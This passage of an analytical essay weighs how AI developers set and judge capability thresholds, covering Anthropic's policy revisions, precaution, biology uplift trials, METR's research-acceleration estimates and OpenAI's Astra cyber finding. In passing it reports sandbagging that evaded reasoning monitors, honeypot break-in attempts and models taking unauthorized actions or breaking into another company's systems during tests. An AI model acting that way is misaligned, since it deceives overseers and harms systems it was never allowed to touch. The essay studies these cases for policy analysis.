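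None of the rewrites from 2025 onwards followed from a better estimate of how much harm faster AI research would cause. Koessler and colleagues say such estimates should gradually replace capability thresholds. Anthropic instead switched from one imperfect proxy to another as each became hard to apply. That is compatible with working in good faith under strict uncertainty, but it differs from the process the defence describes.

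### When a company gains by not declaring a crossing

Safeguards cost money and take time, and under its old policy Anthropic might have had to stop work on a model if it could not put them in place. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, which GovAI reports as one of the arguments for rewriting the policy. Suppose the evidence gives even odds that a model has crossed a threshold, and declaring it would delay the release by six months. The company would bear the whole delay, while most of the benefit of caution would go to other people. It would have a reason to put off the declaration, and could do so without lying by asking for one more study.

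A company can counter this by putting the burden of proof on itself. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It did this when it applied its stronger biological safeguards in doubtful cases. But the company also judged whether it had shown enough, and for Level 4 it decided that a subjective assessment was sufficient.

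Another remedy is to require less of a company that crosses a threshold. After the November declaration, Anthropic's policy commits it mainly to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports. It has to delay a model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has yet to match them. These terms may have made Anthropic more willing to declare a crossing. A company admits more readily to crossing a threshold when doing so brings fewer obligations, but the threshold then offers less protection.

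Handing the decision to outsiders avoids that trade-off. METR reached its view with access to a private version of the report and much unpublished data. It could publicly disagree with Anthropic but could not declare the threshold crossed on the company's behalf.

A footnote in the 2025 policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. GovAI argues that relying on this clause would have encouraged the company to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. When Anthropic turned the harder promises into recommendations, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the company had broken commitments on which people had based important decisions. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might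 do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. Both have a point. Anthropic did give that warning, but many people took the promise as binding, and GovAI says that Anthropic did not correct them.

### Placeholders that become permanent

Laws are slower to change than company policies, so a placeholder written into law can stay in force after it is outdated. Compute thresholds are the clearest example, because lawmakers already use them in statute as a first filter. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that better algorithms alone cut the computing power needed for a given result 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without reaching California's 10²⁶ threshold.

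Defenders can reply that the thresholds are less fixed than they seem. California requires developers to publish capability thresholds but lets them choose and revise their own, and the European Commission can designate models that fall below its compute threshold. In a proposal for legislation published in June, Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also have large AI revenues or research budgets. It added that a capability threshold might make sense "over time", as dangerous models become cheaper to train. The compute threshold will therefore become outdated, but the proposal sets no date for replacing it.

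The whole defence has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum would rely on risk thresholds "if and when robust estimation methods are available", and Koessler and colleagues use almost the same words. Neither says how anyone would know that the methods had become robust, and none of the company frameworks described earlier states what evidence would lead the company to stop using its capability thresholds. A defender might answer, largely correctly for catastrophes, that nobody can write a test for estimation methods that do not exist yet. But cybercrime causes losses every year, so forecasts of those losses can be checked. A company could promise, for example, to adopt a risk threshold for cybercrime once its forecasts of AI-related losses had come within a factor of three of the actual figures for three years running.

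A promise like that is the clearest sign of a real placeholder, because outsiders can hold the company to it. Another sign is a published explanation of why the threshold was set at its current level, so that outsiders could see it change in response to a new finding, such as one about the number of likely attackers. A permanent threshold that people only call temporary would have neither. It would tend to change when it became inconvenient, and its safeguards would lapse before anyone had shown they were unnecessary. Anthropic does better than that in some respects, since it keeps old versions of its policy online and usually gives reasons for its changes.

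Anthropic could also apply the old and new wording to the same models and publish both results. Its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons shows why this would help. Until May 2026, that threshold covered AI systems that could "significantly help" a capable team. It now covers systems that can "functionally substitute" for rare experts. According to The Next Web, the August report says that Anthropic's models may give such teams significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might have fallen short of the old threshold too, because it also required the potential for damage far beyond that of Covid-19, while the new one requires only comparable damage. The reported findings therefore don't establish that the company changed the threshold just before its models reached it.

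## The reply that thresholds are a precautionary device

The placeholder defence leaves open what a company should do when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Supporters of precaution answer that the company should act as if it has. In their view, once a model comes close enough to the threshold that nobody can show it is harmless, the company should apply the stronger safeguards first and study the question afterwards. The company can do this without estimating the odds of catastrophe, so critics cannot accuse it of pretending to know them.

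### What a precautionary principle contains

Environmental law has used this idea for decades. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Other versions are much stricter. The philosopher Neil Manson, in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), found that they share three parts: a harm condition (how bad the damage must be), a knowledge condition (how strong the evidence must be) and a remedy. If an activity meets both conditions, decision makers ought to apply the remedy.

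Someone could combine these parts into a drastic principle that bans any activity that could possibly cause a catastrophe. Manson pointed out that such a principle defeats itself, because the ban might also cause a catastrophe. Suddenly ending fossil fuel use could prevent a climate disaster, but it could conceivably lead to a depression and then a nuclear war.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A regulator who holds back a new drug for more testing protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. There are risks on every side, so a strong precautionary principle forbids approving the drug, delaying it and everything in between. Sunstein thought people find clear advice in the principle only because they look at some risks and ignore others.

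He was criticizing the strong versions of the principle and had little objection to the Rio wording. Other philosophers have tried to defend something firmer than that wording. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel requires people to judge the remedy by the same principle as the danger. If slight evidence counts against a new technology, it must also count against banning it. Where several remedies pass this test, he prefers the cheapest. A filter that stops an AI model from explaining how to grow a pathogen passes easily, since nobody has a plausible account of how the filter would cause a disaster.

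Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following the philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner considers this rule reasonable when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable possible outcomes from the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes far-fetched stories about nuclear war. Both philosophers answer Sunstein by narrowing when the principle applies, so it can't settle some of the cases where people most want an answer.

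### Acting on "cannot rule out"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for these protections, which was the ability to give people with only a basic technical background significant help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" and was applying the standard "as a precautionary measure".

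No danger can be ruled out entirely, and a company that acted on every remaining doubt would soon run into Manson's problem. Anthropic, however, had more than a bare possibility to act on. Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model on tests that stand in for steps in making a weapon, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable sister model, had improved only modestly, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold. In practice, then, the knowledge condition was a marked rise in dangerous abilities together with a failure to show that the model was still safely below the threshold.

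As a remedy, Anthropic used separate AI systems called classifiers to read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and to block a small range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers were meant to stop long sequences of expert help, so Anthropic did not worry much about single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. The company also used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying a file as large as the model would take long enough for someone to notice.

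Anthropic expected the classifiers to need only "moderate" extra computing power, though it admitted they would sometimes block harmless questions. It also kept the option of removing the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. By February 2026 its studies of biological risk were still inconclusive. The provisional protections had become the normal ones, and Anthropic promised to keep protections at least this strong whatever its competitors did.

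OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for users. It treated the system as having High capability in biology and chemistry. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, it conceded that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak of OpenAI thought releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

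OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same classification for the same reason. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cyberattacks. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex system card*, OpenAI treated that programming model as High because it could not "rule out the possibility" that the model had reached the threshold.

Decisions like these are hard to judge afterwards, because the company has usually moved on to a stronger model before anyone learns whether the precaution was necessary. Astra, a more recent OpenAI model, is an exception. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI immediately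 paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

Further tests confirmed the suspicion within 25 days. In one test, described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence before adding security, it would have worked on a Critical model for more than three weeks without that protection. One confirmed alarm does not show how often such alarms are right, but it illustrates how a tripwire can prompt precautions before a danger is confirmed.

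Precaution helped less with the next decision, when to release Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while strengthening the safeguards. In tests where people tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI then concluded that the model's refusals and the other layers of protection were enough. Doubt about a model can justify adding safeguards, but someone still has to judge how much risk remains with them in place, and the misclassification charge applies just as much to that judgement.

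### Safety margins and the burden of proof

An engineer who is unsure how much traffic a bridge will carry can design it to hold several times the expected weight. Developers can leave a similar margin below a capability threshold, so that safeguards are ready before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a margin that allowed for improvements customers or thieves might make to a model in the months after testing. Anthropic conceded that estimating these improvements was "very difficult given the state of research today".

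The first version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer in the model's scale. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not produce "confident buffer predictions". The bridge engineer knows roughly what a lorry weighs, but Anthropic did not know how much more dangerous a model would become if it grew sixfold. Setting the buffer therefore depended on the kind of knowledge that the buffer was supposed to replace.

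The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug company normally has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, while the maker of a new kitchen gadget can usually sell it without approval. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated AI models more like medicines. To avoid the stronger safeguards, the company needed strong evidence that a model lacked the dangerous skills even after testers had removed its safety training and given it the tools a realistic attacker might have. It also had to make "a compelling case" that none of the untested routes to catastrophe carried a substantial risk.

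Nobody could fully meet that last requirement, because it also covers routes that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the company had met it, whereas a drug company cannot approve its own medicine.

A threshold can also warn only of the dangers it covers. The 2025 policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, although it included a commitment to keep studying them. GovAI noted that the February 2026 rewrite removed the references to cyber operations. That summer, Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests, and the company paused some of its training in response.

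### When the remedy is cheap and when it is dear

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion. In one case, a safeguard costing $50 million would prevent it. In another, only a pause in development would prevent it, and the pause would cost $50 billion. Going by expected loss, a remedy is worth its price if

probability of the catastrophe × loss prevented > cost of the remedy

The safeguard is therefore worth its cost if the probability is above 0.05 percent ($50 million ÷ $100 billion), and the pause is worth its cost only if the probability is above 50 percent. Three assessors with very different estimates would decide as follows.

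| Assessor's probability | Expected loss prevented | Pay for the $50 million safeguard? | Accept the $50 billion pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01%** | $10 million | No | No |
| **1%** | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| **10%** | $10 billion | Yes | No |

The assessors split over the safeguard and all reject the pause, including the one whose estimate is a thousand times the lowest.

Someone who follows maximin ignores the first column. The worst outcome is a loss of $100 billion with no remedy, $50 million with the safeguard, and $50 billion with the pause. That person would therefore choose either remedy over none, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion. Gardiner's conditions avoid this extreme. Maximin is reasonable for the safeguard, because a company gives up little by paying for it. But a pause sacrifices $50 billion of benefits that many people would care about losing.

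The size of the catastrophe matters as much as the cost of the remedy. If the loss were $10 trillion, the safeguard would be worth its cost at any probability of catastrophe above 0.0005 percent, and the pause at any above 0.5 percent. All three assessors would then accept the safeguard but disagree about the pause. People who think AI could end civilisation may consider a long pause worth its cost even at probabilities that others would dismiss.

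A company can therefore ignore the odds only when the remedy costs so little that almost any plausible estimate of them would justify it. The ASL-3 safeguards seem to have nearly met that condition. Anthropic later wrote that it had implemented them alone and "at reasonable costs", but doubted it could do the same at higher levels.

### The removal of the pause commitment

Anthropic's 2025 policy also covered the case in which the company could not apply ASL-3 in time. It would then use temporary measures that gave the same protection, and if those failed too, it would withdraw the model from use or delete it. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its ASL-3 security was ready. The company expected to need such steps only rarely. It had yet to define the safeguards for higher levels of danger, but the policy opened with a general promise not to train or deploy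 models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection, which implied that the company would pause if necessary.

GovAI traces the exception for less careful competitors to the first policy in 2023, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version introduced the broader wording. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise, and in April it added a reminder that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit.

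Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats an executive's remark that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

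The worked example gives this argument some support. Suppose rivals carry on, so that a pause by one company removes only a fifth of the danger. Even if a $100 billion catastrophe was otherwise certain, the pause would prevent an expected loss of only $20 billion, which is less than its $50 billion cost. Maximin now counts against the pause too, because the catastrophe could still happen after the company had paid for the pause, and the worst outcome would be a loss of $150 billion instead of $100 billion. If every developer paused, and the total cost was still $50 billion, the worst outcome would again be a loss of $50 billion.

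But the result depends on the assumed loss and probability. If the loss is $10 trillion and the probability is 10 percent, removing a fifth of the danger is worth $200 billion, which easily justifies the pause. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes threats to human existence, so the larger loss is arguably more relevant.

Anthropic's argument is also precautionary. Anthropic acknowledged that a situation in which a careful developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead "has not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for. This is close to the situation Sunstein described, since pausing and continuing each carry an unproven danger. Steel's test does not favor either option, because if a plausible story is enough evidence against pausing, it is also enough evidence against continuing.

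Critics of the change dispute the assumption that a pause would not influence rivals. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and could have prompted other companies and governments to act, whereas a published report in which a company called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract much less attention. Mowshowitz worried that the change would send the opposite signal, asking, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" GovAI also argues that a company that blames a lack of coordination should press harder for regulation. It was less troubled by the loss of the promise itself, partly because it already doubted that Anthropic would keep it.

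Others objected to the way Anthropic had presented the promise. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about the change, quoted an earlier description of if-then commitments under which a company would delay its AI "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Karnofsky conceded in the same post that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is similarly useful because the company makes it before it knows how much money a pause would cost. Anthropic kept its firm promises for safeguards it could already put in place but gave up the promise to pause, which was the one most likely to hurt the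 company.

Within months, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company stopped the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, on unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. It kept its largest training runs on hold for longer, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as having "incurred great cost" in improving its security.

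A leading company can evidently make a short, partial pause without waiting for its rivals. But these pauses followed break-ins and unauthorized actions, so they were more reactive than precautionary. A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, made the same complaint in a post quoted by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*: "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

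Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want something similar. They endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Such an agreement would remove Anthropic's main reason for not promising to pause, though the companies would still have to agree on when to use it.

### Disagreements that precaution cannot settle

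Better estimates of the odds would not end the argument over pausing. Two people could agree that there is a 1 percent chance of a $10 trillion loss and still each call their own position the cautious one. They could disagree about whether to count patients who would wait longer for new medicines among the victims of a pause, or about whether Anthropic falling behind would make the world more dangerous or just be worse for Anthropic.

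Disagreements like these are what the IRGC calls ambiguity, for which it recommends discussion among everyone with a stake rather than precaution. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* know a great deal about how a pause might work, but they all come from the companies that would pause.

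## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

Every defence of thresholds relies on tests of what a model can do. Risk modellers use the results as inputs, and a threshold used as a placeholder is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Even a precautionary rule needs some sign of danger to trigger it. In 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether its models had crossed thresholds for biological weapons and AI research, and OpenAI had to do the same for cyberattacks. The test results were much clearer for cyberattacks than for biological weapons or AI research.

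### From a score to a harm

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of a set of questions about growing viruses. Its developer might infer that the model knows how to grow viruses, and then that an amateur using the model would be more likely to succeed in growing one. Either inference, from score to ability or from ability to real-world harm, can be wrong.

A high score is usually good evidence that a model has an ability, unless the model saw the answers in training. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may have phrased their requests badly or given it poor tools. Tests therefore put a lower bound on what a model can do, which makes it easier to show that a model has crossed a threshold than that it hasn't.

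Tests also become less informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, because they can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Companies then turn to less rigorous evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey of how the company's staff used the models.

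A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable model at the time, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught by systems that read its written reasoning. This emerged when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors. It did this mostly under instruction, and in OpenAI's other tests it broke fewer safety rules than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is little sign that it hides its abilities of its own accord. But a low score is less reassuring when the model could have hidden its abilities. High scores are no less informative, because a model can't fake success on a task it is unable to do.

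The same worry applies to tests of behaviour. OpenAI built "honeypots", simulated tasks that give a model the opportunity to break into the surrounding computer systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in on 56 percent of the tests and Astra on none. The improvement is much smaller if Astra identified the honeypots as traps than if it treated them as real tasks.

The second inference, that ability will lead to harm, depends on people as well as models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, but on one test, which asked for long answers about virology, novices with AI scored lower (0.53) than those without it (0.58). To start an epidemic, an attacker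 would also have to obtain materials, keep cells alive for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. A model that can give the textbook answer may not help much with any of that.

### A laboratory trial in biology

This gap led to the "zone of ambiguity" that Anthropic described in February 2026. Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, but this did not prove that the risk was either low or high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, hoping for a clearer answer, but the results were inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

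Anthropic does not name the trial, but it was probably the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, since the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs, helped fund it. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

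The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which chemicals to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

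Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, that interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of between about 1.6 percent and about 17 percent. The trial is therefore compatible with AI models making novices much less likely to succeed or more than doubling their chances.

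Before the trial, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it, a ratio of 2.25. The result does not rule out an effect of that size. The tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished, which made it difficult to detect a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

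The other results suggest a modest benefit. The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the others. They also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. The researchers also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical one by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

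The novices did not make full use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Even so, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less, so a little more effort would probably not have changed the result.

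The laboratory trial shows that scores from computer tasks can mislead. Accuracy in the computer study rose about three and a half times, more than the largest effect compatible with the laboratory trial, although the two studies' margins of error overlap slightly. A developer who assumed that the computer result would carry over to the laboratory would probably have overestimated the danger from mid-2025 models.

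Those models were soon out of date. The participants gained access to GPT-5 partway through the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it ended. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The researchers warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

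Anthropic still had to judge its newer models. Its lower threshold covers significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists this threshold as likely crossed, on the grounds that the model could save even experts substantial time. Although Anthropic considered the threshold likely crossed, it put the catastrophic risk from known weapons at "very low but not negligible" in the same assessment, partly because of the safeguards.

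Anthropic's August Risk Report put its models below the higher threshold, at which a model could replace rare experts in work on new kinds of weapon. Nobody could check this judgement with a larger version of the Boston trial, because a realistic test would require some of those experts to start designing a new weapon. It has to rest on smaller exercises and specialists' opinions of the models' work.

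### Measuring the pace of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed several times and now depends mainly on whether AI capabilities are improving at twice the earlier pace. A single test score cannot show how fast capabilities are improving, so people have tried to infer the pace from how Anthropic's staff work and from long series of test results.

One method starts with computer code. Benzinga (2026) reported that by August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software. METR (2026) showed in July how to turn such a change into an estimate of how much faster researchers work. In the simplest version,

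speed-up = M^β

where M is how many times more code they produce and β is the share of their time they used to spend on coding. If researchers spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, they work √8, or about 2.8, times as fast. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI systems may also write longer code to do the same job. If half the new code were padding, M would be four and the speed-up would be only two.

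Anyone using such an estimate still has to convert researchers' productivity into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it observed, which implies a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes this conversion and argues that a fortyfold gain would do far more than double progress.

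Because of this disagreement, two people could accept the same measurement of staff productivity at Anthropic and still disagree about whether the company was near its threshold. If progress rises with some fixed power of productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed progress up by only about 1.3 times. If progress rose with the square root of productivity instead, the same gain would double its speed.

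METR also tried to measure progress directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

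That conclusion draws on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The lower estimate might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

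METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear right answers, and AI may be speeding up the messier parts of research by less.

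Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Some of the public evidence also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once it included Anthropic's latest internal models, and that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. METR, which had access to the redacted material, still wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

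In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was still less than twofold, but its estimate was already close to that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, although only the second figure is above the threshold.

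In November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, before measurements had shown whether it had. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and an early version of its prospectus had warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In the 10 November version, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based the declaration on the overall trend and expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of its prospectus, which may have encouraged Anthropic to declare early.

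Anthropic's policy allows for a forecast because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A forecast also suits a threshold meant to give warning, since a company that waited for proof of a runaway acceleration would get it late. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from the assessment and the policy's wording that the threshold looked crossed. But nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right.

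### Working attacks as evidence

OpenAI had a simpler job with Astra, because its Critical threshold concerns attacks on well-protected computer systems. Testers can let a model try to break into a computer set aside for the purpose. If it succeeds, they have a working attack and much less left to infer.

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score may only mean that the model had seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. On this version, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known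 about.

Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both. Besides the browser attack described earlier, it combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account complete control of the machine. Astra was the first model that OpenAI concluded had met the Critical threshold.

Outsiders have to take part of OpenAI's result on trust because they cannot repeat the tests. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws counts as Critical only if a model can do it in "many" systems, but the examples OpenAI described involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had some reason to exaggerate, since a model with this ability will interest security firms. It had a stronger reason to play the result down, because Critical models need costly safeguards and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release to build them.

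The finding is also about Astra's ability, not the harm it would cause. The results on the new set of flaws came from a special-access version of Astra for defenders, while ordinary users get a more restricted model. How much damage Astra adds depends on who gets around those restrictions and whether defenders use similar models to fix flaws first.

### Evidence, caution and forecast

| Threshold | Judgement in 2026 | What settled it | Main doubt that remains |
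|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, known biological and chemical weapons** | Likely crossed | Caution from 2025 onwards, supported by later tests | How much current models help novices in a laboratory |
| **Anthropic, new kinds of weapon** | Not crossed | The company's judgement | Nobody can run a realistic trial |
| **Anthropic, AI research** | Crossed | A forecast, supported by an uncertain trend | Whether progress has really doubled and will keep accelerating |
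| **OpenAI, Critical cyberattacks** | Crossed | Caution for 25 days, then working attacks | Whether the results extend to "many" systems |

Only the finding about Astra rests mainly on direct evidence. In cyber tests, developers can safely rehearse something very close to the harm, and one clear success is strong evidence. In biology, safe rehearsals are less like the actual harm, and researchers have to look for a difference between two groups of people who mostly fail. In AI research, developers have nothing to rehearse, because the threshold compares the speed of a whole company's work with its past speed, which nobody measured very carefully.

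The proxy at issue in the misclassification charge is therefore measurable only in some cases. Critics who say that tests cannot establish a crossing are wrong about Astra, but that case does not show that tests can establish one in biology. A confirmed crossing in either field would still not provide the probability of a catastrophe.

An inconclusive test also does little to show that a danger is ambiguous. What Anthropic calls a zone of ambiguity is mostly a lack of data. A standard calculation suggests that a trial with roughly 300 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate in Boston. Such a trial would be expensive, but it could settle the question for the models it tested. More data could also show which of METR's two explanations accounts for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. People who disagree today because the tests are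 weak might well agree after seeing better ones.

The practical difficulty is that trials are slow. If a trial takes eight months from its first session to publication and a new model appears every few months, the results will always be about a model that few people still use. Researchers could shorten the delay by running trials continuously and adding each new model as it arrives. Until someone does, companies will keep deciding under strict uncertainty on a question that an experiment could answer.

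No experiment could settle all of the disagreement. Suppose a perfect trial showed that a model multiplies a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by exactly 1.4. Anthropic's lower threshold depends on whether the help is "significant", which the trial could not settle. Someone worried mainly about an epidemic might say it is, while someone worried about the students and doctors whom the safeguards would obstruct might say that 1.4 is too little to justify them. Anthropic could end that argument by naming a number in advance, but it would have to choose the number on grounds other than the test results.

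## Whether estimates of catastrophe agree

Even a perfect capability test would not give a company the probability of a catastrophe. Experts asked for that probability give answers from about zero to 99 percent. A regulator could not calculate much with that range unless there were reason to expect it to narrow.

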